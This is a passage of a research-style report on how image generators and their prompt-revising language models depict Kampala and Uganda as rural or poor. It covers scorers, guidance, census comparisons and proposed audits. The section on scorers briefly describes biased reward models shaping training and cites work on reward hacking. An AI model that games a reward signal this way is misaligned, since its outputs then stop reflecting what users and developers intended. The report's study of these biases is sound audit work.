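| India, Flux 2 Dev | "kurta" (a long shirt) | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India, SDXL Lightning | "unpaved" | 6.7% | 0% |

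Only the prompt changed, which is good evidence that revising it caused the differences. The Australian result is the closest to the Kampala complaint. Most Australians live in cities, and the original prompts produced no deserts, but the revised prompts produced them in about a seventh of the pictures. A language model can therefore shift a country's scenes away from towns by rewriting the prompt before the image model runs.

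For India, by contrast, revising the prompts removed the one clear sign of a rural or poor setting, unpaved ground. SDXL Lightning drew it for about 18 of the 269 original prompts and for none of the revised ones. Marigolds and rickshaws became typical instead. One stereotype seems to have replaced another, and a rater looking for poverty would have counted this as an improvement.

The experiment didn't include an African country and used only GPT Image's revisions. In a follow-up on Switzerland, revision again added stereotyped details, such as fondue, on top of the effect of writing the prompt in German, French or Italian. In the pictures that the commercial systems produced, 33% to 46% of the most characteristic visual words, depending on the system, were also characteristic of the revised prompts. The image models probably supplied much of the rest.

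### Traditional clothes in everyday scenes

In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) used DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (Nano Banana Pro) to each generate images of people of 206 nationalities cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. Alsudais labelled 28.4% of the 2,060 images as showing traditional clothing. The share was 70.4% for the Middle East and North Africa, 65.0% for South Asia and 53.3% for low-income countries. In 15.9% of the jogging and football images, somebody wore clothes unsuited to the sport.

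DALL·E 3's revised prompts often contained the word "traditional", which was not in the original prompts. It appeared in 50.3% of the revised prompts that produced pictures with traditional clothing and in 16.6% of the others.

That gap overstates the link between the word and the clothes. "Traditional" appeared in 88% of the revised cooking prompts, where it may describe the dish, but in only 1% of those about laptops, and cooking pictures showed traditional clothing far more often whatever the cause. Suppose the word had no connection with clothing within each activity, and DALL·E 3's traditional images were divided among the activities in the same way as those of the two models together. The mix of activities alone would still produce roughly 39% against 22%, so about half of the gap may have nothing to do with revision changing people's clothes.

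The pattern also occurs without visible prompt revision. Google's interface returned no revised prompts to Alsudais, yet 25.7% of Gemini's images showed traditional clothing, compared with 31.1% of DALL·E 3's. Gemini's results were also more strongly associated with national income. Prompt revision, or the caching that Kiden and colleagues suspected, could still have caused the Kampala images, but outsiders can't check either.

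These prompts all named a country but no city. The test also measured clothing, which is a poor guide to setting because people wear traditional clothes in capitals too. Each combination of country, activity and model had only one image, so the regional totals are much more reliable than the result for any one country.

### Following a capital through both stages

Only the Vienna study by Liu and colleagues covers both the revised prompts and the resulting images for a capital. The researchers recorded the first landmark in each revised prompt and the landmark in the foreground of each image. GPT-4o worked with GPT Image 1 or its smaller version, while DALL·E 3 revised prompts automatically.

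| Main landmark | GPT-4o: revised prompts | GPT-4o: images | DALL·E 3: revised prompts | DALL·E 3: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Stephen's Cathedral | 18 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| The Danube | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Other landmarks | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| None identified | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the revised prompts were more varied than the images. The inverse Simpson index, a measure from ecology, can express this variety as the number of equally common landmarks that would be just as varied. It equals 1 / Σp², where p is each landmark's share. Excluding cases with no landmark, the index is 2.3 for GPT-4o's revised prompts and 2.0 for its images. For DALL·E 3, it is 1.8 for the revised prompts and 1.5 for the images.

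These differences are small for 30 sessions, and the counting method may explain part of them. A prompt can easily mention a river first, but the river is less likely to count as the foreground landmark in a picture full of buildings. A prompt that began with the Danube may also have mentioned the cathedral later.

Individual sessions show more clearly what the image model contributes. Four of DALL·E 3's revised prompts contained no identifiable landmark, but all four resulting pictures showed St. Stephen's Cathedral, so the image model must have added it from its own associations with Vienna. It could likewise show a village for a capital that it associates with villages, even if the revised prompt didn't mention one. In another session, the revised prompt started with the Danube but the picture showed landmarks from Dresden, so a correct revision doesn't guarantee the right city.

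### Instructions that users never see

Some newer image models use a language model to encode the prompt together with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) reports that removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded text. Models built this way also had a stronger demographic skew than older designs.

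This kind of bias wouldn't appear in a revised prompt, because it can occur even when the product hasn't rewritten anything. The study also found that specifying one characteristic of a person could strengthen the bias in that person's other characteristics. If the same is true of places, naming a city might make the setting more urban but strengthen the bias in how income is shown. The tests covered only people, so this is speculation.

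### Can automatic scores reward stereotypes?

An alignment scorer is a model that rates how well a picture matches its prompt. Alsudais tested three: CLIP, which developers also use to filter training data; ALIGN, which is similar; and GPT-4.1 mini, a language model from OpenAI that can read images. All three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothing, although no prompt had asked for it:

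| Scorer | Pictures with traditional clothing | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| ALIGN | 26.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.0 | 74.4 |

The scales differ between rows, so only the two numbers within each row are comparable. When Alsudais removed the country from the text and scored the same pictures again, ALIGN and GPT-4.1 mini gave higher scores to the other pictures instead. CLIP still scored the pictures of traditional clothing slightly higher.

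The reversal suggests that the country's name caused most of the preference in two of the scorers, but it doesn't prove that they responded to the clothes. The pictures with traditional clothing came disproportionately from certain regions, and they may have contained buildings or faces that the scorers associated with those countries. A stricter test would compare two pictures of people from the same country that differ only in clothing.

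Such a preference would matter if a developer used the scorer in training. In a common method, the model generates several pictures for a prompt, the scorer rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make pictures like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this many times can turn a small preference into a strong default. If the scorer associated "Kampala" with villages, training would shift the model's pictures of the city toward villages and away from streets of office blocks.

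A product can have the same problem without further training if it generates several pictures and shows only the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of a model's pictures for a city are rural and the scorer always rates rural pictures higher. If the product generates four pictures, the user would see a rural one whenever at least one of the four was rural, which is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76% of the time. The effect would be smaller if the scorer favored rural pictures less strongly.

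Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that scorers can change who appears in a picture. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, they started with pictures from prompts that didn't specify race, such as one for a doctor at work, and repeatedly adjusted the random noise behind each picture to raise its score. With two popular scorers, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that originally showed Black people as White afterwards.

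This finding may still be consistent with Alsudais. The scorers here gave higher scores to the majority group rather than to anything traditional, but the prompts named no nationality. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that scores for pictures of workers followed the real share of women in each occupation in the United States, which suggests that scores are higher for whatever usually accompanies the words in the prompt. For "a doctor" that may be a White doctor, and for a named country it may be traditional dress.

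Training can have similar effects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that widely used scorers, including those for alignment with the prompt, each introduced their own biases into the models trained on them. But nobody appears to have tested whether scorers give higher scores to rural pictures of capitals. A scorer that rewards attractive pictures could instead make every city look rich.

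### How guidance exaggerates an association

Guidance can turn a moderate association into a near-certainty. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the version that most diffusion models use. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

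The strength, s, is 1 when there is no extra push. Above 1, the picture moves further towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from pictures in general. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the idealised result in terms of probabilities:

guided P(image | prompt) ∝ P(image | prompt) × [P(image | prompt) / P(image)]^(s − 1)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The ratio in square brackets measures how distinctive an image is of the prompt.

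Suppose rural scenes make up 20% of all the images a model has learned from, but 50% of those linked to a place name. Rural scenes are then 2.5 times as common with the name as in general (50 / 20), while other scenes are only 0.625 times as common (50 / 80). This makes rural scenes four times as distinctive of the name (2.5 / 0.625). Without extra guidance, half of the generated pictures are rural. At a guidance strength of 3, the formula multiplies the odds of a rural picture by 4², from 1:1 to 16:1, so 94% of the pictures are rural. This assumes all rural scenes are equally distinctive.

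Guidance doesn't favour the countryside as such. If the model associates a name with fewer rural scenes than it has learned from overall, guidance makes the pictures more urban. The invented example about captions in the discussion of training data shows how much this could matter. In the table, the column for strength 1 repeats its estimates for Kampala, and the other two add idealised guidance, with the overall rural share still at 20%:

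| Captions that name Kampala | Rural share at strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 62% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Guidance turns a gradual difference in what the model has learned into a nearly all-or-nothing difference in the pictures. In the middle row, most of what the model has learned about Kampala is urban, yet most of the guided pictures are rural. This is the clearest way guidance could override a city's name.

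Real samplers follow the formula only roughly. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that neither of two standard sampling methods produces the idealised distribution. This is because the formula describes finished pictures, while guidance acts on noisy ones at every step, and the errors don't cancel out. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a simple mathematical case in *What does guidance do?*

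In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in FLUX-Klein-9B, a current open model. They chose prompts that, at a guidance strength of 1, produced a nearly even split between two kinds of picture, such as an animal or object facing left or right. They then raised the strength, using the same 512 samples of starting noise each time. One kind of picture became more common, but the other didn't disappear even at high strengths.

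The experiment supports the idea that guidance reduces variety, but it gives two reasons to distrust the figure of 94%. The effect had a limit, while the idealised formula has none. The kind of picture that guidance favoured was also not obviously the more distinctive one, because facing left is no more typical of most subjects than facing right. Pfrommer and colleagues instead predicted which kind guidance would favour by generating a picture from noise without the coarse structure that normally determines its layout. The result is a sort of central image for the prompt, and guidance draws other pictures towards it. If the central image for "a street in Kampala" were a village street, guidance could make villages more common even where the formula predicted otherwise.

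No published study appears to have tested how guidance affects pictures of capitals. With an open model, a researcher could generate "a street in Kampala" from the same starting noise at several guidance strengths and count the rural scenes.

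## When is a rural or poor picture of a place wrong, and whom does it harm?

A count of village scenes doesn't by itself show that a model has depicted a place wrongly. That depends on what the pictures should have shown, and the people who judge generated images have used at least four standards:

- Each kind of scene should appear about as often as it does in reality. In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues describe a method of this kind called OASIS, which compares how common a feature is among people of a nationality with how common it is in the generated images.
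- The pictures should cover the whole range of conditions evenly. Basu and colleagues considered whether an ideal set would look affluent and well kept or would run from poor to rich, and chose the full range because it is more inclusive.
- Residents should recognise the place, which is the standard behind the community evaluation by Kiden and colleagues.
- The picture should contain what the prompt asks for, and anything else is up to the model.

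The same set of pictures can meet one of these standards and fail another. Uganda is a good test because the country and its capital differ so much.

### Where and how Ugandans live

Most Ugandans live in the countryside. The 2024 census found around 27% of the population in urban areas, according to Semafor's *World Bank agrees $540M Uganda urbanization financing package*. Estimates based on United Nations data are a little higher. ProfitBridge's *Uganda Urban Population*, which reproduces a World Bank series, gives 15.6 million urban residents for 2024, or about 31% of the 50 million people the United Nations estimates live in Uganda. The World Bank quotes both that total and the census's 45.9 million.

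The right share of village scenes will also change. The World Bank (2026) projects that Uganda's urban population will more than double in the next two decades, so a model whose images match the country today would gradually come to show too many villages.

Kampala is very different from the country as a whole. The figures below come from two census reports, the Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *National Population and Housing Census 2024* (2024) and its *Kampala Capital City County and Division Profiles* (2025):

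| 2024 census | Uganda | Kampala |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45.9 million | 1.8 million |
| People per square kilometre | About 190 | 9,125 |
| Households in the subsistence economy | 33.1% | 1.7% |
| Households with mains electricity | 25.3% | 90.9% (for lighting) |
| Households short of food (moderate or severe) | 46% | 37.2% |

A third of Uganda's households are subsistence households, which produce mainly for their own use and can't meet their basic needs. Kampala, the capital, has very few of them, but more than a third of its households still face food shortages. The city is therefore almost entirely urban and still has a great deal of poverty.

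Some things that make a picture look poor are ordinary in Kampala. Charcoal is the main fuel for 70.3% of the households there that cook, and only 10.6% of households own a motor vehicle. A charcoal stove would probably lower the affluence score of a picture of a Kampala home, but the stove would be an accurate detail.

Many Ugandan city dwellers also live in informal settlements. The government's 2025 population report puts the share at around 60%, according to Semafor. Older data from UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for towns and cities, reproduced in IndexMundi's *Uganda*, show a fall from 75% in 2000 to 48.3% in 2018. These figures cover all of Uganda's towns and cities, so Kampala's share may differ.

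Slum figures are also hard to use as a guide to how a place looks. Under the United Nations definition, a household lives in a slum if it lacks any one of four things: improved water, improved sanitation, enough living space or a durable building. A crowded family in a solid brick house counts, though a photograph of the street wouldn't show the crowding. The share of streets that look like a slum is therefore probably lower than the share of people who officially live in one.

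The name "Kampala" can also include suburbs outside the city boundary. UN-Habitat's *Uganda Country Brief* (2023) estimates that 41% of the country's urban population lives in the capital. By the census figures, that would be about 5 million people, nearly three times the number inside the boundary, so UN-Habitat is probably counting the suburbs as well. A house with a garden on an unpaved road could be in one of those suburbs, and many people would still call the place Kampala.

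### Matching reality

Under the first standard, around 70 of every 100 pictures of "a house in Uganda" should be rural. A user who complains that most of them show villages is asking for something less accurate. The right share may be lower for other subjects. Offices are mostly in towns, so 70% would be too high for pictures of Ugandan offices.

A typical Ugandan village house doesn't have a thatched roof. According to Atukunda's *Census Report* (2025), 74.7% of households across the country have roofs made of iron sheets. Even if all the remaining roofs were thatch and all of them were in the countryside, thatch would cover fewer than half of rural homes. Brick is also the most common wall material, used in 60.7% of households, compared with 21.2% for mud and poles. A model that usually draws thatched mud huts for "Uganda" may be right to show a rural setting but wrong about the typical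 house.

Accurate images of Kampala would show almost no villages but plenty of poor streets. It would be a mistake to show a thatched hut as an ordinary home in the capital, though one of the city's best-known monuments, the royal tombs at Kasubi, has a huge thatched roof.

### Showing the full range

An even spread works reasonably well for wealth within a country because it includes both a farmer's house and a banker's. But it isn't realistic. If the five levels of affluence appeared equally often, a fifth of the Ugandan scenes would look luxurious, while 51.5% of Ugandans live on less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank's *Uganda Economic Update* (2026).

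The standard fails if an auditor applies it to the setting of a city. *GeoDiv* had no question about rural and urban scenes, but its formula can be applied to them. Pictures of Uganda that matched the census's split of 73% rural to 27% urban would get a diversity score of 0.79, and an even split would get the maximum of 1. A set of Kampala pictures that were all urban, as they should be, would score 0. Adding villages would raise the score until they made up half the set.

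Basu and colleagues avoided this problem because they applied the score to whole countries and reported average affluence beside it. But a high diversity score is a good result only if the place itself varies in the attribute the question covers.

### Asking residents

Residents can spot mistakes that no census table covers, but people from the same country don't all know the same things. In Kiden and colleagues' study, some pictures of Switzerland showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German rater kept giving these pictures low marks for coherence, while the French-speaking raters didn't notice the mistake. Repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness upset Irish raters living abroad more than those still in Ireland, because the pictures reminded the raters abroad of slights they had experienced as foreigners.

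Residents are the obvious people to judge pictures of a named city, but it is harder to choose raters when the prompt names only a country. Raters who come mostly from the capital may reject village scenes that would look familiar to most people in the country. Residents may also object to a picture because it is unflattering and accept one that is flattering but untypical. Asking residents whether they recognize a place is therefore a better way to find specific errors than to decide how many pictures should be rural.

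### Following the prompt

The last standard can be applied to a single image, without statistics or a panel of raters. But it can't detect a skewed default at country level, because a thousand pictures of the same village hut would each match the prompt "a house in Uganda".

Here is how the four standards apply to three possible defaults:

| Standard | Villages for "Uganda" | Poor streets for "Kampala" | Thatched huts for "Kampala" |
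|---|---|---|---|
| Match reality | About right if towns also appear | Possibly right | Wrong |
| Cover the range evenly | Too rural | Too poor | Wrong |
| Residents recognise it | Ugandan raters objected | Not tested separately | Probably wrong |
| Follow the prompt | Acceptable | Acceptable | Wrong |

The complaint about Kampala is therefore much stronger than the general complaint that image generators make Uganda look rural. It doesn't depend on a preference for variety or flattering pictures.

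For the remaining cases, the right standard depends partly on what the picture is for. Kiden and colleagues asked their workshop participants to think about images for a history book and for a fantasy novel, which need different kinds of accuracy. The illustrations in a school geography book about Uganda should probably match reality when taken together. Someone who wants one picture for a story set in Kampala mainly needs the model to follow the prompt.

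### When an accurate average still misleads

A model can be accurate across thousands of images and still give an individual user an unbalanced impression. If villages appeared in 73% of a model's pictures of Uganda, exactly matching the census, most people who asked for one picture would see a village. Someone who asked for four would have a 28% chance of seeing no town (0.73⁴).

The problem is worse if the model shows the most likely scene every time. Most Ugandans live in rural areas, so a single picture of a village would be defensible, but a set showing only villages would leave out the more than 12 million people who live in towns and cities.

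An average can hide the same problem with wealth. A set of scenes has an average affluence score of 2 if every scene scores 2, but also if two-thirds score 1 and a third score 4. Only the second set shows that the country has rich people as well as poor ones, and an auditor who checked only the average would miss the difference.

This is a good argument for variety, but not for making every picture look richer. A model that drew an upscale suburban house each time would leave out far more Ugandans than one that drew a village each time. Developers can make that mistake when they try to correct a model that shows poverty by default.

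### Do the people depicted agree?

Raters from Uganda and Switzerland both thought stereotyped pictures could affect tourism, but in opposite ways. A Ugandan rater said that foreigners who saw the images "will not be attracted to visit", which could hurt the economy. The Swiss raters thought stereotypes of their country might help, because Switzerland uses the same idealised scenery to attract visitors.

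Kiden and colleagues attribute the difference to power. The Swiss raters felt that their country had more control over its image, so they worried less about how a machine portrayed it. That may be part of the reason, but the mountain scenery in the Swiss pictures was also more flattering than the huts and poverty in the Ugandan ones. If Gemini had drawn Uganda as lakes and national parks, the Ugandan raters might have reacted much as the Swiss did, even though those pictures would also have been mostly rural.

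Other participants in the project were less troubled by poor or rural scenes. Workshop groups looked at pictures of children, including the one generated from a prompt for a Congolese village. A South African participant thought this picture reflected everyday "socio-economic realities in rural Africa", and a Lebanese participant said the pictures in general mirrored existing realities. But a British participant found the African children "very regimented" and was reminded of images that the United Nations and charities used to distribute.

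According to the paper, none of these three was from the Congo, so this was a disagreement among observers more than among the people depicted. They may also have been talking about different things, since a picture can be right about a place and still show its people as objects of pity. The village was accurate because the prompt had asked for one, while the British participant objected to how the children were arranged.

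### What harm has anyone documented?

The best-supported harm to users is extra work. Workshop participants from minority cultures needed more attempts than others to get a picture that represented them, and some never succeeded. One participant from Myanmar had tried to generate images of Rohingya culture on "almost every AI platform" and kept getting people with the wrong facial features.

Kiden and colleagues don't report how many attempts each group needed, so the evidence is testimony, not measurement. It also concerns cultures rather than cities. But someone in Kampala would face the same burden if they had to keep adding "modern", "urban" or "paved road" to get a picture of their own street. If the app was reusing earlier images, as the researchers suspected, a bad first picture could make later attempts worse too.

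The raters' judgements that some images were demeaning are also evidence of harm, though they don't measure distress. Across the eight countries, raters' satisfaction and emotional reactions were not strongly related to whether they had found a stereotype or a demeaning connotation. Some Irish raters laughed at pictures they also described as offensive. A demeaning image may do harm without upsetting the person who rates it, and the reverse is also possible.

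Researchers found charity-style imagery in a newer Google model. On 4 December 2025, The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* reported that they had entered "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. The tool sometimes added the logos of large charities, though the prompt hadn't mentioned any.

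Google released Nano Banana Pro after Kiden and colleagues published their study, so the association between Africa and grass-roofed huts persisted beyond the version of Gemini they tested. The prompt, though, named a continent rather than a country or city, and it described charity work, which makes a poor setting more likely. The volunteer's race is harder to excuse, since the prompt didn't specify it and people of every race volunteer in Africa.

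The logos also create a risk for the charities. Many aid organisations have rules about how they portray the people they help, and a fake picture with a real logo could make one of them appear to have broken its own rules. The reported results show that the model produces such pictures, but not that anyone has mistaken one for a real campaign.

### Harms that people predict

The effect on tourism is the raters' prediction. Kiden and colleagues didn't measure bookings or travellers' opinions. The prediction could be wrong even if the pictures do influence people, because many visitors come to East Africa for its countryside and wildlife. Pictures of disrepair seem more likely to put off business travellers and investors than people planning a safari.

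All these predictions assume that the pictures change what viewers believe. People who know Kampala will recognize a thatched hut as a mistake and may lose only time, but someone who has never been there has no reason to doubt the picture. Outsiders are therefore the most likely to be misled, while Ugandans would bear any loss of visitors or investment. Researchers could test whether the pictures change beliefs by showing people abroad generated pictures of Kampala, asking them what share of the city's homes have electricity, and comparing their answers with the census.

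A wrong default could also matter in town planning. The World Bank is lending and granting $540 million for roads, drains, street lighting and markets in 10 Ugandan cities and 26 municipalities. Most of the country's urban areas rely on "basic" plans, according to the programme's appraisal, quoted in allAfrica's *Uganda Gets $540 Million Funding for Cities, Municipalities*. A town with few planners might well use an image generator to show residents what a new street could look like.

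If the model drew a village lane instead of a crowded street, local officials would probably reject the picture. They might miss a subtler mistake, such as a wide, empty road where the real one has market stalls and motorcycle taxis on both sides. Residents would then be giving their opinion on a plan that had no room for the stalls and taxis.

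## How can such a default be measured?

An auditor can compare generated images with real photographs, have a vision-language model rate the generated images, or ask people who know the place to judge them. Researchers have done all three for countries and larger regions. The only published check of whether images of a capital look rural appears to be by Kiden and colleagues, in which about three people looked at three images.

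### Distance from real photographs

The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It uses Inception, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, to convert each picture into 2,048 numbers. The real pictures and the generated ones then form two clouds of points, and the distance between the clouds is:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

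Here μ is the centre of a cloud, Σ is a matrix that describes its spread, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If the clouds have the same centre and spread, the distance is 0.

If each picture is described by one number, FID is the squared difference between the averages of the real and generated pictures, plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the number rises with how built-up a scene looks, and real photographs of Kampala average 5. One model draws villages that average 2, another draws skyscrapers that average 8, and all three sets have the same spread. Both models then have an FID of 9, so an auditor would learn that both differ from the real city but not which one draws villages. FID also takes thousands of images to estimate reliably, so it would be useless for a set of three.

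Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, avoided FID because it mixes realism and variety in one figure. They measured three things separately:

- **Realism.** Around each real photograph, the method draws a sphere that reaches to one of its nearest neighbours among the other real photographs. Realism is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere.
- **Variety.** This is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated image.
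- **Consistency.** CLIP scores how well each picture matches the name of the object in the prompt. The researchers reported the score at the 10th percentile, because the worst pictures revealed the most about failures.

Realism alone could be badly misleading in the Kampala case. Imagine a reference set of 100 photographs of the city, three of which show a village-like scene on its edge. If a model produced 100 village scenes that all fell inside the spheres around those three photographs, realism would be 100%. Variety would be only 3%, so the auditor would know that the model was leaving out most of the city. Someone would still have to look at the pictures to find out what it was drawing instead.

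Hall and colleagues' consistency score would not detect this default, because it compares each picture with the object's name alone. They chose this partly to limit the effect of CLIP's own biases about places. For "a house in Kampala", the comparison text would be "house", so a clear picture of a thatched hut would probably score well.

In 2023, the team tested five models on 27 kinds of object, using for comparison 180 real photographs from GeoDE of each object in each world region. Adding the name of a region to the prompt lowered both realism and variety in four of the five models. For "car in Africa", almost all the pictures showed boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like surroundings, which were rare in the real photographs. Naming an African country instead gave more variety and more infrastructure, though rural surroundings still dominated. The team based its descriptions of the scenery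 on looking at samples, and none of the prompts named a city.

When the researchers used Dollar Street as the reference set, the result for Africa reversed, and adding "in Africa" to the prompt made the generated pictures match the real ones better. Dollar Street's photographers had deliberately visited poor and remote places, so the set had more photographs that resembled a stereotyped picture of Africa. The choice of reference set can therefore determine whether a model passes.

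GeoDE has a different drawback for this question. Its rules require the object to fill at least a quarter of the photograph, which leaves less room for the street or fields behind it.

### Ratings by a vision-language model

*GeoDiv* uses no reference photographs. Five language models generate questions about each kind of object, such as whether a house has a flat or sloped roof, and another model merges their lists. For every picture, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first checks that the feature in each question is visible and then answers the question. It can choose several answers or "none of the above".

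The diversity score for a question comes from the shares of the different answers:

diversity score = (exp(H) − 1) / (number of answers − 1)

H is the entropy of the shares, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each answer. Exp(H) can be read as the effective number of answers. It is 1 if every picture has the same answer, and equals the number of possible answers if all are equally common. The rest of the formula rescales this to run from 0 to 1.

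Here is how the score works for two invented sets of pictures rated for affluence:

| Affluence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor scenes | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2.1 | 0.31 |
| Mostly rich scenes | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% | 3.9 | 0.31 |

In both rows, H is 0.80 and exp(H) is 2.23, so the score is 1.23 / 4, or 0.31. The average distinguishes the two sets, but the score doesn't, because it depends only on how evenly the pictures are spread. It would be the same if the model turned every poor scene into a rich one.

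The same thing would happen with a question about whether a scene is rural. A set of Kampala pictures with 80% villages and one with 20% villages would both score 0.65. For a yes-or-no question, an auditor should report the percentage instead. *GeoDiv* has no such question yet, so it might show that Kampala looked poor but not that it looked like a village.

### How well do the automatic ratings match people's?

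Basu and colleagues checked the model's ratings on 40 images for each of 14 countries. Three people from the country rated each image. The model's ratings had a correlation with theirs of 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for the object's physical condition. The check did not include Turkey or Nigeria. Egypt was the only African country in it, and its correlations were below average, at 0.62 and 0.58.

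These figures are respectable for such a subjective task, since the human raters' own scores had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with one another. But a rank correlation measures whether the model ranks pictures in the same order as people do, not whether its scores are right. If the model rated every Egyptian picture one point too low, the correlation would stay the same.

Egyptians rated the Egyptian pictures and Japanese people rated the Japanese ones, so nobody tested whether a 3 for Egypt meant the same as a 3 for Japan. The check is therefore better evidence for the ranking of pictures within a country than for the gap between countries. A stricter test would have the same people rate a mixed set of pictures of several countries.

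In a test of 240 pairs of a picture and a question, the model's answers about visible features matched the majority of human raters 87% of the time for objects and 85% for backgrounds. When Basu and colleagues repeated the analysis, the scores for a set of pictures varied by only about 0.01, but repeating the same measurement can't reveal a consistent bias.

### Are the automatic raters biased themselves?

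Vision-language models also learn from web pictures, so they may share the associations that an auditor wants to detect. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested this by asking four models where Google Street View pictures were taken. For 60 large cities, the models named the right city 48.8% of the time if it was one of the 50 with the most millionaires, and 41.7% otherwise. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for the weakest model, LLaVA, and 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

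Within a country, the models guessed the best-known city too often. Lagos made up 43.7% of GPT-4o's guesses on Nigerian pictures, though only 10% of the pictures showed Lagos.

Huang and colleagues also report that models tend to place modern urban scenes in rich countries. GPT-4o placed urban scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice. The paper gives examples of this but no counts, and newer models may do better. If the pattern is real, an auditor shouldn't test generated pictures of Kampala by asking a model what place they show. The model might fail a realistic street of office blocks by answering "San Diego" and pass a village by answering "Uganda".

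In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate 3,000 street scenes from around the world. The models rated each scene for qualities such as safety, beauty and wealth, once with a neutral prompt and once from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. In all three models, the neutral scores were closest to those given from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America and furthest from those given from the viewpoint of sub-Saharan Africa.

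Wealth was the most sensitive quality, with an average shift of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, depending on the model. This matters for *GeoDiv*, which uses one of the same models to rate affluence. A standard deviation on a five-point scale can't exceed 2 points, so even the largest of these average shifts would be less than half a point, while the affluence gap between the poorest-looking and richest-looking countries in *GeoDiv* was 1.2 points. Viewpoint alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though this test wouldn't detect a bias that was present from every viewpoint.

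Automatic raters seem to be more reliable when the question is concrete. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025), Mushkani compared seven models' answers with those of 12 Montreal residents on 100 street scenes, half of them computer-generated. Most of the models matched the residents more closely on visible features than on subjective impressions. Even the best model's overall agreement was modest, at 0.31 across all 30 questions on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The study covers only one city, but it's a good reason to ask a model whether an image shows fields or a thatched roof instead of whether the scene "feels rural".

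### Ratings by residents

Residents can notice a wrong setting without being asked about it, as the Ugandan raters did for Kampala. But an audit's results depend heavily on which people the auditor asks.

*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024), by several of the *DIG In* researchers, collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. Annotators in different locations often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotyped picture represented a region. Recruiting raters from just anywhere in Africa therefore wouldn't be enough to evaluate pictures of Kampala, because someone in Lagos might accept a village scene that a person from Kampala would reject.

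*Going PLACES* recruited students in four secondary cities: Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. Each student typed a prompt, saw 12 images from several models, and submitted any that seemed harmful, with an explanation. In the written comments from Ghana and India, the most common type of demeaning image made an everyday place look poor and dirty. The students had asked for streets, homes, workplaces and children in cities, and some images showed poverty even though the prompt suggested high social status.

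This is useful evidence that residents of towns outside Uganda have similar complaints. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because only about 15% of the submissions included a written comment, and a language model grouped the comments before the researchers read them. The Nigerian students wrote too few comments to analyse.

Because the students submitted only failures, the method would also not show how often the generator depicts Kampala as rural. One village scene in 50 attempts would look the same in the data as one in a single attempt.

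### Prompts for an audit of Kampala

A good audit would combine the three methods. It would use real photographs as a standard, ask concrete questions about every picture, and involve residents where their knowledge matters. It would also need prompts that differ only in the place they name:

| Prompt | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A photo of a house | What the model draws when the prompt names no place |
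| A photo of a house in Uganda | The country's default |
| A photo of a house in Kampala | Whether the capital's name changes that default |
| A photo of a house in Tororo | Whether the name of a smaller Ugandan town has the same effect |
| A photo of a house in the city centre of Kampala | Whether the model can draw an urban scene in Uganda when the prompt asks for one |

Comparing the prompts would help to explain the result. If the pictures for Uganda and Kampala are equally rural while those for the city centre are urban, the model can draw a Ugandan city, but the name "Kampala" isn't enough to make it do so. If the city-centre pictures are rural too, the association with the countryside is strong enough to override an explicit instruction. If the pictures for Tororo look as urban as those for Kampala, the model may simply be responding to the presence of a town's name.

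The audit should repeat the five prompts for a street and for a person, because results for one subject may not hold for others. The prompts for a person also allow a comparison with the original study. None of the prompts should contain "typical" or "traditional". Running the same set for Kenya and Nairobi would show whether a capital with more photographs online gets fewer rural and low-income scenes.

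Each image should come from a new session, with the prompts in random order, so that pictures of Uganda can't influence those of Kampala. If the product shows its revised prompts, the auditor should save them and count how many mention a village or a city. The auditor should also record the date and exact model version, since products change often.

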